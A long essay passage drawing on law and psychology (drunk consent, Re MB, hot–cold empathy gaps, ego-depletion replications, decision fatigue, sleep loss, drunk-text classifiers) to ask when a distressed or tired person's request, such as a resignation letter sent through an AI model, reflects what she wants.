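In *Intoxication*, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer (2003) considers cases in which a woman clearly signals consent while voluntarily drunk. He separates several claims that people tend to confuse. The responsibility claim is that someone who chose to get drunk is responsible for what she then does. The intoxication claim is that drunk consent is always invalid because drink undermines the capacity that consent requires. Wertheimer points out that we can infer little from the responsibility claim alone about whether the woman's consent is valid.

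This resolves most of the puzzle. Convicting the man who threw the punch holds him responsible for injuring somebody who had no part in his drinking. The question of the woman's consent is about whether another person may do something to her. She can be responsible for being drunk without having given anyone permission for anything. Similarly, somebody who falls asleep drunk on a train is to blame for missing her stop, but the passenger beside her gains no right to her purse.

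The two rules are also closer than the puzzle suggests. English lawyers say that a drunken intent is still an intent and that a drunken consent is still consent. Under the ordinary law, a man who deliberately hits someone while drunk is guilty, and a woman who is drunk but can still choose, and agrees, has consented. The two rules differ only for people too drunk to form the intention or make the choice.

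For those people, *Majewski* remains open to criticism because it treats the recklessness of getting drunk as a substitute for recklessness about the blow, although the man may have had no idea while drinking that he would hit anyone. German law more openly places the fault in the drinking, where the responsibility claim places it. Someone who was too drunk to be responsible for an attack can't be convicted of it, but section 323a of the German Criminal Code makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to get that drunk if one then commits an unlawful act.

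In contract law, a drinker's responsibility does affect whether her word binds her, which seems to count against Wertheimer. Williston would hold the writer of the drunken offer to it partly because she should not be able to use her own misconduct to defeat the claim of someone she has misled. But this is a way of deciding which of two people should bear a loss, and it applies only when the other person has been innocently misled. It does not show that she made a real choice, and someone who knew she hadn't cannot rely on it.

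Wertheimer's distinction does not show that any particular drunk consent is invalid. A court still has to find out whether the person could choose. The distinction also does not settle how to judge a case in which two people have sex when both are too drunk to consent. If each lacked capacity, each has a complaint, and blaming only one of them requires a further reason, such as that one of them started it or carried on.

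The distinction explains why the assistant shouldn't send the woman's resignation letter just because she chose to open the wine. Her choice to drink is a fair reason for her to bear the consequences if she sends the letter herself and her manager hires a replacement, but it isn't evidence that she wants to resign.

### The moment, the recipient and the chance to undo it

These rules differ, but they nearly always depend on the person's condition at the time of the choice. Mervin Hyland had a history of alcoholism, but he was still bound by a note that he had confirmed while sober. Similarly, a woman's good judgment on other nights does not show that she was able to consent on the night in question. The exception is the criminal law on voluntary intoxication, under which judges consider the earlier decision to drink.

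The legal rules also depend on whether the result can be reversed. Once sober, a person can cancel or confirm a voidable contract, so a court can let it stand in the meantime. (Consumer law also gives buyers of some goods a cooling-off period, whether or not they had been drinking.) Police can repeat an interview the next morning. Nobody can undo sex or an operation, so the person who wants to go ahead must first make sure that the other has capacity.

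What the recipient knew also matters under most of these rules, and an assistant's involvement can affect that. The Restatement protects a drunk person only if the other party has reason to know of her condition. Lucy was standing in front of Zehmer when he wrote out the agreement and could judge how drunk he was, but the woman's manager would be reading an email. If she has told the assistant about the six glasses, it has information that he lacks. If it then corrects her spelling and adds a polite last paragraph to the letter, it removes the few signs that might have made him call her before accepting.

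## Panic, pain and acute distress

Someone who is sober, informed and clear about what she wants can still be too frightened to choose it. The leading English case is the Court of Appeal's *Re MB* (1997). Miss MB was about 23, forty weeks pregnant and terrified of needles. Her baby was lying feet first, and her doctors estimated that a vaginal birth carried a 50% risk to the baby, though she was in little physical danger. They recommended a caesarean section, and she agreed.

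Over the next five days she signed two consent forms but refused every needle. An anaesthetist offered her a mask instead, although a mask increases the risk that a patient will inhale the contents of her stomach. She agreed to the mask, withdrew her consent, then agreed again. At nine in the evening on 18 February 1997 she got onto the operating table, saw the mask and pushed it away.

Within an hour the hospital obtained a ruling that doctors could operate and use reasonable force. Her appeal began at eleven that night and failed at about one in the morning. Later that morning she signed another form and cooperated with the anaesthetist, so nobody had to use force, and she had a healthy boy.

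### A standing decision and a momentary refusal

A psychiatrist who saw Miss MB that evening had no doubt that, when she was not facing the procedure, she understood the need for a caesarean and consented to it. He thought that once she panicked, the needle or mask so dominated her thinking that she could not weigh anything else. The judges accepted this and found her temporarily incompetent. They said she had refused the prick of a needle, not the surgery. Her doctors could therefore act in her best interests. The judges considered that she wanted the child born alive, and that she would probably suffer lasting psychological harm if it died or was born disabled.

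If Miss MB had been competent when she pushed the mask away, her refusal would have bound the doctors despite her earlier signatures, even if the baby had died, so the judges did not treat a settled wish as automatically overriding a passing one. They used her standing decision as evidence that panic, and not an objection to surgery, had produced the refusal. Once they had found her incompetent, it also helped to show what was in her interests.

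Miss MB had been refusing blood tests since December, so although the panic came and went, the fear behind it lasted for months. After the first ruling she told her barrister by telephone to appeal, which looks more deliberate than pushing away a mask. The psychiatrist said he would expect her to have trouble balancing the issues for some time after a panic. That is plausible, but it makes a finding of incapacity hard to disprove, because anything she said against the operation that night could count as an after-effect.

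The judges added, for later cases, that shock, pain, severe fatigue, confusion and drugs can remove a person's capacity completely, but anyone relying on these factors must be satisfied that they have actually left the person unable to decide. The same applies to panic, which may paralyse the will, because fear of an operation may also be a rational reason to refuse it. Panic, indecision and irrationality can be evidence of incapacity but do not in themselves amount to it.

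The Court of Appeal explained how a phobia could prevent a true decision by quoting an 1870 judgment about a person whose attention is so fixed on one object that it shuts out everything else he ought to consider. This closely resembles alcohol myopia, because a frightened person and a drunk person may both know all the relevant facts but be able to think about only one of them.

### Mispredicting one's own wishes

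When Miss MB agreed to the mask, she may have sincerely expected to go through with it. People in one emotional or bodily state tend to mispredict what they will want in another, a mistake the economist George Loewenstein calls a "hot-cold empathy gap". Fear, pain, hunger, craving and sexual arousal are hot states, and a calm, comfortable person is in a cold one.

*The Heat of the Moment* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2006) describes earlier studies in which people's current state affected their judgments about a different situation. People who had just exercised expected thirst to bother them more, if they were lost without food or water, than people who were about to exercise did. Patients with a heroin addiction who had just had their regular dose of a maintenance drug valued an extra dose a week later about half as highly as those still waiting for theirs. People also make the opposite error,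 as when hungry people overestimate how much they will want food later. So a frightened woman may wrongly expect to feel the same at lunchtime, while a calm friend may underestimate what she is going through.

Labour pain comes at a roughly predictable time, so researchers can compare women's preferences before, during and after it. Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, asked a small group of women how they weighed avoiding pain against avoiding anaesthesia. About a month before the birth, and again in early labour, they tended to prefer avoiding anaesthesia. In active labour their preferences shifted towards avoiding pain, and a month after the birth they had shifted back.

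Christensen-Szalanski explained the change by discounting. People give less weight to distant events, so the pain counted for more once it was close. Loewenstein objected in *Out of Control* (1996) that, if this were the whole explanation, some women should have changed their minds as the date approached, before the pain began. He thought the women had been unable to imagine the pain properly while they were comfortable. Discounting would mean that the women gave too much weight to the present during labour, while a hot–cold gap would mean that they made the mistake earlier, when they decided without knowing how bad the pain would be.

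The study was small, and it recorded what women said they valued, which may differ from what they would have chosen. It is also tempting to treat the calm answers before and after the birth as outvoting the answer given in between. But a woman who says a month later that she would rather have done without anaesthesia no longer has to bear the pain. (Women who write birth plans face this problem in advance.)

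### The experiment on sexual arousal

Ariely and Loewenstein studied 35 male students at the University of California, Berkeley. The men took a laptop away with them and answered questions about sex on a scale from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"), either in their ordinary state or while sexually aroused. The main comparison used the 24 men who answered in both states.

Arousal changed many answers considerably. On whether they would keep trying to have sex after a date said no, the men's average answer rose from 20 to 45. On whether they would use a condom even if the woman might change her mind while they fetched it, the average fell from 86 to 60. The average across all eight questions about unsafe sex barely changed, because some answers rose while others fell. Aroused men agreed more strongly that condoms reduce pleasure and spontaneity, and were less willing to use them. Their factual beliefs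 hardly changed. They were as sure as before, at 92, that a woman can become pregnant even if the man withdraws. The researchers suggest that arousal left the men's knowledge of the risks intact but changed how they weighed those risks against pleasure. Miss MB's psychiatrist gave a similar account of her panic.

Twelve of the men answered the questions while calm both before and after their aroused session, with at least a day between sessions. The two sets of calm answers did not differ significantly, so the recent experience of arousal apparently did not teach the men to allow for its effects.

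The study had serious limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It measured intentions rather than behaviour, it included only men, and nobody could check whether they had followed the instructions. Imhoff and Schmidt, in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, add that the aroused men had a more complicated task, because they also had to rate their arousal and move between pictures and questions. If some of them clicked carelessly, their answers would have drifted towards the middle of the scale. The average on the items the researchers expected to rise did go from 36 to 53.

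Imhoff and Schmidt ran two laboratory experiments to test this, with 84 and 86 students who listened to erotic or neutral stories. Arousal made both men and women more willing to consider uncommon or risky sex. It did not make them more willing to break social rules unrelated to sex, as it should have if aroused participants were just clicking carelessly. However, the researchers excluded participants from both analyses if their reported arousal didn't match the story they had heard. When these participants were included, the effect remained in the first experiment but was no longer statistically significant in the second. *Love on the Brain*, a replication with 91 men and women, found a smaller effect than the original.

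*Sexual Arousal and Implicit and Explicit Determinants of Condom Use Intentions* (Wolfs, Bos and colleagues, 2018) helps explain how a hot state might work. In the study, 27 men watched an erotic film and a nature documentary. They rated using a condom almost equally wise after each film (80 and 83 out of 100). After the documentary, only these stated attitudes predicted whether the men expected to insist on a condom. After the erotic film, their automatic associations, measured with a computer test, also helped predict this. The sample is small, so the result is tentative, but it suggests that people in a hot state can keep their values yet be guided less by them.

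Arousal seems to matter much less for decisions that have nothing to do with sex. Jahedi, Deck and Ariely (2016), in *Arousal and Economic Decision Making*, showed 144 men either explicit or neutral pictures and had them make choices for real money. The explicit pictures had a negligible effect on the men's arithmetic, patience and choice of snacks. They made the men slightly more willing to gamble for gains, but the risky option paid more on average in most of those gambles. Looking at pictures may arouse people less than the original procedure did. Still, the result doesn't support a general rule that people in a hot state decide everything badly.

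### What acute stress does in the laboratory

To study how stress affects decisions, researchers usually have volunteers give a speech to unfriendly judges or hold a hand in icy water, then compare their decisions with those of an unstressed group. They do not put volunteers through anything like what Miss MB experienced.

Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand combined 32 studies of this kind in *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2016). Stressed people took more risks, pursued rewards more and made somewhat worse decisions, but the average difference was only 0.17 standard deviations. If we picked one stressed and one unstressed participant at random, the stressed one would show this pattern more strongly about 55 times in 100. The effect was larger (0.26) in tasks where taking risks was a bad strategy, and almost zero (0.01) in the others.

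The findings behind these averages vary considerably. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* lists experiments in which stress made men bolder and women more cautious, others in which it made men more cautious, and others with no difference between the sexes. The effect may also depend on the time since the stress began, according to *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner*, which tested people's choices immediately and again after 20 and 45 minutes.

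*No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* combined 11 studies and found that stress had no reliable effect on people's willingness to wait for a larger sum of money. The estimate was imprecise, with a plausible range from −0.57 to 0.20 standard deviations, so a moderate effect is still possible. An earlier meta-analysis had found that stress made people impatient.

There is better evidence that stress impairs the mental abilities used in making decisions. In another meta-analysis, *The Effects of Acute Stress on Core Executive Functions*, Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016) found that it impaired working memory, which holds information in mind, and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between ways of thinking. Both help a person compare several consequences of a choice. *Trait Anxiety Leads to "Better" Performance?* reports a possible example from a gambling experiment,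 in which stressed participants judged the odds as well as the others did but were worse at adjusting their bets accordingly.

In Shields (2016), however, people who had just been through a stressful task did better than those who had not on a test of everyday decision-making competence, which covers skills such as applying a rule consistently. Moderate stress may make people concentrate, so a woman who is nervous about a resignation letter may be thinking perfectly well. None of these experiments shows what happens in outright panic. The best evidence on that is still clinical descriptions like the one in *Re MB*.

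### What a distressed person may know

In a hot–cold gap, calm and distressed people both predict badly, though the discussion so far has treated the calm person as the standard and the distressed one mainly as a source of error. Calm people forget what pain and fear are like, and they make plans that somebody in pain will have to carry out.

The judges in *Re MB* discussed a case in which this probably happened. C, a woman in labour, had already had one caesarean and said that she would rather die than have another. Her obstetrician thought she was fully competent. The judge, who had very little time and almost no information, decided that anyone who talked that way during the pain and stress of labour could not weigh up even a trivial decision. The Court of Appeal doubted that he had the evidence to overrule the obstetrician. C had been through the operation, which gave her knowledge that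 the judge lacked. She later consented, but this does not show that she had been unable to decide, because competent people also change their minds.

Pain can give someone the same kind of knowledge about a treatment. Suppose a patient agrees to six months of chemotherapy after reading the list of side effects, then asks to stop in the second month, after nights of vomiting. A doctor who holds her to the original plan prefers the opinion she formed before she had experienced the treatment to the one she formed afterwards. The doctor may still ask whether better medicine for the nausea would change her answer. A single terrible night may not be representative of the remaining four months. She has also learned more about the treatment's burden but not about its benefits, and she may be unable to give much weight to the years she could gain.

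Fear and anger can also make a person take seriously something she has learned to overlook. A woman whose partner hits her may resolve to leave after each attack, then stay once he has apologised and the house is quiet. Friends who tell her to wait until she is calm are asking her to decide in the state in which she always chooses to stay with him. Loewenstein's theory predicts that she will then underestimate how frightened she was. Her calm might also depend on hope, or on a habit of not thinking about the violence, so it is not a neutral state from which to judge her fear. The danger that frightens her is real and will remain after she calms down.

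Miss MB's case differs in this respect. Her fear gave her no information about the injection that would have helped her to decide, and by the psychiatrist's account she wanted the whole procedure over and done with. But a refusal can be sound even when other people see no good reason for it. In 1998 the Court of Appeal ruled in favour of a woman whose doctors had overridden her considered objection and performed a caesarean, although she was competent to refuse it. The Legal Action Group's *R v Collins, Pathfinder Mental Health Services NHS Trust* records that she remained angry about her treatment and at first rejected her baby.

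### When the hot state is better informed

Ariely and Loewenstein suspected that their aroused participants had predicted their own behaviour more accurately than the calm ones, but had no way to check. If they were right, a man who admits while aroused that he would skip the condom knows himself better than he did when he was calm. That doesn't mean he is making a better choice, because he has learned how strong the temptation is but nothing about the risk of infection. A hot state can improve someone's knowledge of one part of a decision while distracting them from the rest.

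How much weight a patient's distress deserves depends partly on when the consequences of her decision fall. A woman in labour who asks for pain relief is deciding mostly about the next few hours, and nobody is better placed to judge how bad they are. Doctors have good reason to defer to her request, even if she said the opposite a month ago, as long as she can still understand what the anaesthetic involves. If she asked between contractions to be sterilised so that she would never go through this again, most of the consequences would fall in the years after the pain had ended, and a doctor would have good reason to ask her again the following week.

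It also matters whether the emotion responds to something that will still be there once the emotion passes. Fear of a violent partner does, but a person who panics at the sight of a mask may not consider it dangerous an hour later. Someone who has only a written message often cannot tell which kind of fear it expresses, and the writer may not know either.

The woman who writes her resignation letter in panic after a colleague's warning may have good reason to be afraid. The colleague may have seen a list of names, and a calm woman might have dismissed the warning as gossip. But resigning could still be a mistake, because she might be entitled to severance pay if the company dismissed her and to nothing if she left first. Like the stressed gamblers who read the odds correctly but placed the wrong bets, she may have understood her situation and still responded poorly.

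Suppose the same woman wrote to the assistant at the same hour, panicking as badly as she was over the letter, and asked it to book a taxi and a hotel room before her husband woke up. She can cancel the hotel room in the morning, but waiting until she is calm could leave her in the house with him.

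## Exhaustion and the disputed evidence on decision fatigue

The woman who has been awake for thirty hours is sober and fairly calm. Feinberg lists fatigue among the conditions that distort judgment, and most people would agree that tired people decide badly. But that belief combines three claims. The first, which psychologists call ego depletion, is that self-control runs down with use, so that resisting one temptation makes it harder to resist the next. The second, known as decision fatigue, is that the quality of people's choices falls over a long run of decisions. The third is that lack of sleep impairs judgment. Lack of sleep and a long run of decisions can each occur without the other, since someone who has slept well can still face two hundred decisions in a day.

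### Two tasks in a row

Roy Baumeister and his colleagues introduced ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply, in 1998. In their best-known experiment, people who had to resist chocolate gave up on unsolvable puzzles after about 8 minutes, while the others kept trying for 19 to 21 minutes, according to Simply Psychology's *Ego Depletion Theory*. Most later experiments have the same design. Participants first do either a task that demands self-control or an easier version of it. Everyone then does a second, different task that also demands self-control. If the supply is limited, those who had the harder first task should do worse on the second.

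Researchers report the difference between the two groups as d:

d = (average score after the easy task − average score after the hard task) ÷ standard deviation

In *Ego Depletion and the Strength Model of Self-Control* (2010), Martin Hagger and three colleagues combined 198 published tests and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations (d = 0.62). The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. They calculated that it would take 50,445 unpublished experiments with an average effect of zero to cancel this result.

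Carter and McCullough (2014), in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, reanalysed the same tests after failing to produce the effect in their own laboratory. They noticed that smaller experiments had reported larger effects. This is what we would expect if researchers and journals mostly published the small experiments that happened to succeed. The line they fitted to the results was roughly:

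reported effect = −0.10 + 2.72 × standard error

The standard error measures how imprecise an experiment's estimate is, and it is larger when there are fewer participants. On this line, a standard error of 0.25 corresponds to an effect of 0.58, close to Hagger's average. A standard error of zero, meaning a perfectly precise experiment, corresponds to an effect of −0.10, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect.

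This kind of correction can underestimate a real effect. *How to Make Nothing Out of Something*, a defence of ego depletion, objects that a later analysis by Carter and others still found an effect of 0.43 before correction, even though that analysis included many unpublished experiments. Further reanalysis was unlikely to settle the matter without new experiments whose methods were fixed in advance and whose results were published whatever they were.

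### Three large replications

Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis organised the first of these, published in 2016, in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource*, people pressed a button whenever a word on a screen contained the letter "e", but those in the depletion group had to hold back if the "e" was near another vowel. Everyone then picked the digit that differed from the other two in sets such as 112, where its value (2) conflicts with its position (third). The effect size was 0.04. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs criticised the replication in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*. In their reply, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) point out that all but one of the laboratories had predicted a substantial effect, so the project was not run by sceptics.

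Dang, Barker and colleagues, in *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*, used a different pair of tasks with 1,775 people in 12 laboratories. The hard version of the first task was a Stroop task in which most of the words did not match their ink colours. In the second task, people had to resist looking at a flash on one side of a screen so that they could identify a letter on the other. The effect was 0.10, small but statistically significant, compared with 0.48 in an earlier experiment with the same tasks.

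The largest replication was *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021), in which 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people using tasks that experts on depletion had proposed. The effect size was 0.06. The data were about four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was an effect of around 0.30.

The last column of this table converts each estimate into a comparison between two people, one from each group, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

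| Evidence | Data | d (95% interval) | How often the person who had the hard task does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues, 2010 | 198 published tests | 0.62 (0.57 to 0.67) | 67 times in 100 |
| Carter and McCullough | the same tests, corrected for bias | −0.10 (−0.23 to 0.02) | 47 times in 100 |
| The 2016 replication | 23 laboratories, 2,141 people | 0.04 (−0.07 to 0.15) | 51 times in 100 |
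| Dang and colleagues | 12 laboratories, 1,775 people | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) | 53 times in 100 |
| Vohs and colleagues | 36 laboratories, 3,531 people | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) | 52 times in 100 |

An effect of 0.06 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. If an assistant learned that the woman had spent the afternoon being polite to a difficult client, it would know almost nothing new about how well she could control herself that evening.

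Vohs and colleagues looked for but did not find a stronger effect in people with less self-control or in those who believed that willpower runs out, two groups in which the average could have hidden a large effect. They excluded about 30% of participants under rules set in advance, far more than they had expected. With everyone included, the effect was statistically significant but still tiny, at 0.08.

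### Whether the tasks were too weak

In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister replies that experiments fail mainly because they do not create the depleted state. He argues that ego depletion is a kind of fatigue, and that the 2016 team wanted something quick that a computer could administer. Discover reported that Hagger and Chatzisarantis said they chose their tasks on his recommendation. Baumeister says he only passed on a colleague's suggestion, without knowing anything about the procedure.

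The 2021 data allow a test of his reply. In 16 of the laboratories, participants wrote a story for five minutes, and the depletion group could not use any word containing the letters A or N. They rated this 3.09 standard deviations harder than ordinary writing, yet their scores on the next task were almost the same as the other participants' (d = 0.01). If effort alone used up self-control, this procedure should have produced a clear effect.

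The test is not decisive, because the second task may have been a poor measure of self-control. In some laboratories, people estimated such things as the number of seeds in a watermelon. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, point out that the scoring compared these estimates with those of an earlier sample, not with the correct answers. In the other 20 laboratories, people tried to trace figures, most of which were impossible to complete under the rules. The depletion group gave up about 27 seconds sooner, after some 16 minutes instead of 17, but giving up on an impossible puzzle isn't obviously a failure of self-control.

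Baumeister's point about fatigue has better support. Across all the laboratories, the hard tasks made people feel only slightly more tired (0.24 standard deviations), and those who reported more fatigue showed a larger depletion effect. However, participants rated their fatigue after finishing the second task, so some may have reported feeling tired because they had just done badly.

Hagger and Chatzisarantis note that the tasks in the 2016 replication lasted about as long as those in many earlier experiments that had found depletion. If a few minutes of effort is too little to deplete anyone, it was also too little in those experiments. Baumeister therefore cannot easily dismiss the replications because their tasks were too short and still count the older results in his favour.

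A 2025 study by Junhua Dang and others used much longer tasks. According to Inzlicht's *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, 2,078 people in 14 laboratories did 30 to 40 minutes of intensely demanding work before the second task. The researchers found a moderate effect that hardly varied between laboratories. Baumeister regards this as a vindication. Inzlicht, a psychologist who has occasionally worked with Dang, finds the result convincing but thinks it shows ordinary mental fatigue. The result does not support the original theory that a few minutes of restraint could use up a special resource.

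Inzlicht's reading is more useful to someone judging a request because it focuses on how long a person has been working rather than how often she has resisted temptation. He adds that, on the leading theories of fatigue, tired people become less willing to make an effort, not less able. Baumeister himself found that depleted people could still perform well if they had a good enough incentive. A tired woman may therefore agree to a bad phone contract because reading it feels like too much effort, yet think carefully about leaving her job.

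### The judges before lunch

The most famous evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole hearings. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges, who took two food breaks a day. At the start of each session, the judges ruled in favour of about 65% of prisoners. The share fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions wear judges down until they fall back on the easiest option, leaving the prisoner where he is.

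This explanation assumes that the order of the cases was unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) challenged that assumption in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*. They learned that the parole boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners won about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. The success rate would therefore tend to fall during a session even if the judges never tired. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation.

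Andreas Glöckner argued in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016) that the way judges manage their time could explain part of the decline in favourable rulings before breaks. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and unfavourable ones about five. A judge who can guess which cases will be long and avoids starting them just before lunch will end the session with short cases, most of them refusals. Glöckner simulated judges who managed their time this way but never tired, and their favourable rulings also declined towards the break. He concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect. There may still be a smaller effect, but the parole data are not enough to determine its size.

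Even if we accept the study's explanation, it fits the resignation letter badly. The worn-out judges supposedly chose to leave things as they were. The same fatigue would lead a woman to put off the decision and stay in her job, making her less likely to send the letter. It would better explain a request, at the end of a long day, for the assistant to renew all her subscriptions without her looking at them.

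### Doctors and nurses at the end of a shift

Medicine offers better data because clinicians make similar decisions many times a day and keep records of them. *Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics* (Linder et al., 2014) examined more than 21,000 visits to doctors for respiratory infections and found that the odds of an antibiotic prescription were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a session than in the first. *The Impact of Time at Work and Time Off From Work on Rule Compliance* (Dai et al., 2015) found that hospital staff's compliance with hand-cleaning rules fell by about 9 percentage points over a typical twelve-hour shift.

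Inzlicht cites findings of this kind as evidence that hours of work have real effects. They probably do, but it is harder to show that the effects come from making decisions. A doctor who is running late may write a prescription because that takes less time than explaining why the patient doesn't need one. Patients seen late in a session may also differ from those seen early.

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, a 2025 study by Andersson and colleagues, dealt with this problem more directly. It used records from a Swedish telephone service whose nurses judge how urgently callers need care. The nurses' schedules varied in a way that made their tiredness on some calls close to random, so differences between callers were less likely to distort the comparison. The researchers had predicted that tired nurses would rely more on their own habitual judgments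 and rate cases as more urgent, but they found neither effect. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times more likely if fatigue made no difference than if it did.

Telephone triage follows set guidelines, which may protect tired nurses from mistakes they would make elsewhere, and the researchers do not rule out weaker or more specific effects. But the study tested decision fatigue in hard, repetitive work, where it ought to appear. Its results are a good reason not to assume that people's decisions get worse as they make more of them in a day.

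### A night without sleep

The evidence on sleep loss is much less disputed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) combined 70 articles on people who had gone without sleep for up to 48 hours. The largest effect was on simple attention. Sleep-deprived people had more lapses (failures to respond in time) by 0.78 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen sleep-deprived person would do worse than a randomly chosen rested one about 71 times in 100. The effect on reasoning accuracy was only about 0.13 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

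The common comparison between sleep loss and drinking comes largely from Dawson and Reid's *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (1997), which reported that 17 hours awake impaired performance about as much as a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05%, and 24 hours about as much as 0.10%. By that measure, the woman who has been awake for thirty hours would be over the usual American driving limit. But the study tested hand-eye coordination, which matters a great deal for driving and very little for deciding whether to resign.

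Reasoning tests may also fail to detect how sleep loss affects larger decisions. In *One Night of Sleep Loss Impairs Innovative Thinking and Flexible Decision Making* (1999), Harrison and Horne kept a small group of people awake for 36 hours and had them play a business game in which the market kept changing. They reasoned about written arguments as well as before, but played the game much worse and tended to stick with strategies that had stopped working. The study was too small to give a reliable estimate of the effect, but it suggests that the woman could give sensible reasons for her letter and yet fail to reconsider it when the assistant mentioned something new, such as a bonus due next month.

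Exhausted people may not notice how impaired they are. Van Dongen and colleagues (2003), in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, limited some volunteers to six hours in bed a night for two weeks. By the end, the volunteers' attention and working memory had declined about as much as they would after a night or more without sleep, but they felt only slightly sleepy. If the woman tells the assistant that she is tired but thinking clearly, she may be sincere but wrong. The same result implies that many people who have slept slightly too little all week are impaired without mentioning it.

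### Long mental effort

The woman has also spent most of her thirty hours on the quarterly accounts. Wiehler and colleagues (2022), in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*, compared people who did hard mental tasks for more than six hours with people who did easy versions. By the end of the day, the hard-task group had shifted towards choosing rewards that came sooner or took less effort. Their brain scans also showed more glutamate, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, in a region involved in self-control. The researchers think this build-up makes further self-control harder, but they did not show that it caused the change in choices.

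Shorter periods of effort may affect how people treat each other. In *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity and changes in aggressivity and punishment* (2024), Ordali and colleagues had volunteers spend 45 minutes on tasks that demanded self-control. Afterwards, parts of the front of the volunteers' brains showed sleep-like slow waves while they were awake, and they behaved more aggressively in games played for money.

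Both results could bear on the letter. Resigning would bring immediate relief, while most of the drawbacks would come later, and a woman who is quicker to become hostile may judge her manager more harshly than she would after a weekend's rest. But choosing between small sums of money in a laboratory is very different from deciding about a career, and neither study shows how often such a shift would change what a person decides.

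### When tiredness is a reason to doubt a request

An assistant has almost no reason to doubt a user's request just because she has made many decisions that day or has had to restrain herself. Hours of demanding work give slightly more reason, mainly when the request would bring quick relief but problems later. A whole night without sleep gives more reason still, but the strongest evidence on sleep loss concerns lapses of attention, and evidence about its effect on weighing up a large decision is limited.

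The assistant would also need some reason to think that tiredness had produced the request. This is harder to establish than for drink or panic, because the theories disagree about what a tired person will do. If tiredness weakens her self-control, she would be more likely to send an angry letter, but if it makes her avoid effort, she would leave things as they are. She may also stick with her earlier plans and send a letter she decided on when she was rested. Since tiredness could explain either sending the letter or not sending it, these theories give the assistant little help in deciding whether the letter is really hers.

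Tiredness is also extremely common. Nurses, new parents and people with two jobs make many of their decisions while short of sleep, and some of them will not be properly rested for months. If others discounted what they asked for until then, they would lose control of much of their lives. (The hour at which a message arrives is a poor guide in any case, since someone writing at 2 a.m. may have got up at six in the evening.)

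On Feinberg's variable standard, thirty hours awake can still matter when a choice is grave and hard to reverse. It would justify asking the woman whether she wants to send the letter now or after she has slept, but not dismissing a clear answer, since she can probably still follow the argument for waiting and reject it.

The assistant can check for lapses of attention without questioning a person's decision. After thirty hours awake, a woman who has wanted to leave her job since March may still put the wrong leaving date in her resignation letter or address it to the whole department.

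## Reading intoxication or distress from what a person writes

An assistant that receives a typed request at 2 a.m. has only the text, the hour and whatever the writer chooses to mention, whereas a doctor can smell drink on a patient or hear him slur his words. The assistant has to infer from this limited evidence whether the woman with the resignation letter is drunk, panicked or exhausted, and experiments suggest that such inferences are often wrong.

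### From a message to a guess

Possible signs of intoxication or distress include angry, affectionate or obscene wording, misspellings, repeated letters and capitals. The hour also makes drinking or tiredness more likely, but the assistant can use it only if it knows the woman's time zone. Her typing might slow down or need more corrections. Researchers who study typing ask volunteers to install a special keyboard, but an assistant usually receives only the finished message. If she writes "I'm drunk", that is probably better evidence than all the rest, although people also write it as a joke or an excuse.

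A classifier is a program that sorts messages into categories. To build one, researchers collect messages and label each as, say, drunk or sober. They describe every message by a list of features, such as the words it contains and whether it has spelling mistakes, and the program finds the combination of features that best separates the two groups. It can then score new messages, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a message counts as drunk. A lower cut-off catches more drunk writers but also flags more sober ones.

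Anyone can ask a large language model whether a writer seems drunk, without first training it for the task. But to measure how often it is right, researchers still need messages from people whose condition they know, and these are hard to get.

### Learning from people who announce that they are drunk

In *A Computational Approach to Automatic Prediction of Drunk-Texting*, Joshi and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier to detect drunk tweets, using Twitter users' own hashtags as labels. They collected 2,435 tweets with hashtags such as #drunk and #imdrunk, then deleted the hashtags so the classifier could not rely on them. For comparison, they took 5,644 other tweets by the same people. The features included single words, pairs of words, spelling mistakes, repeated letters, capitals and the balance of positive and negative words.

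The classifier labelled 78.1% of these tweets correctly, but 70% of the tweets were sober, so labelling every tweet sober would have been 70% accurate. Most of the useful information came from the words. A classifier using only spelling, capitals and the other features of style was hardly more accurate than that 70%, and it identified only 6% of the drunk tweets.

The researchers then tested the classifier on 510 new tweets, and it was right 64% of the time. Labeling every tweet sober would have been right 62% of the time. Three human readers averaged 68.8% on the same tweets and often disagreed with one another.

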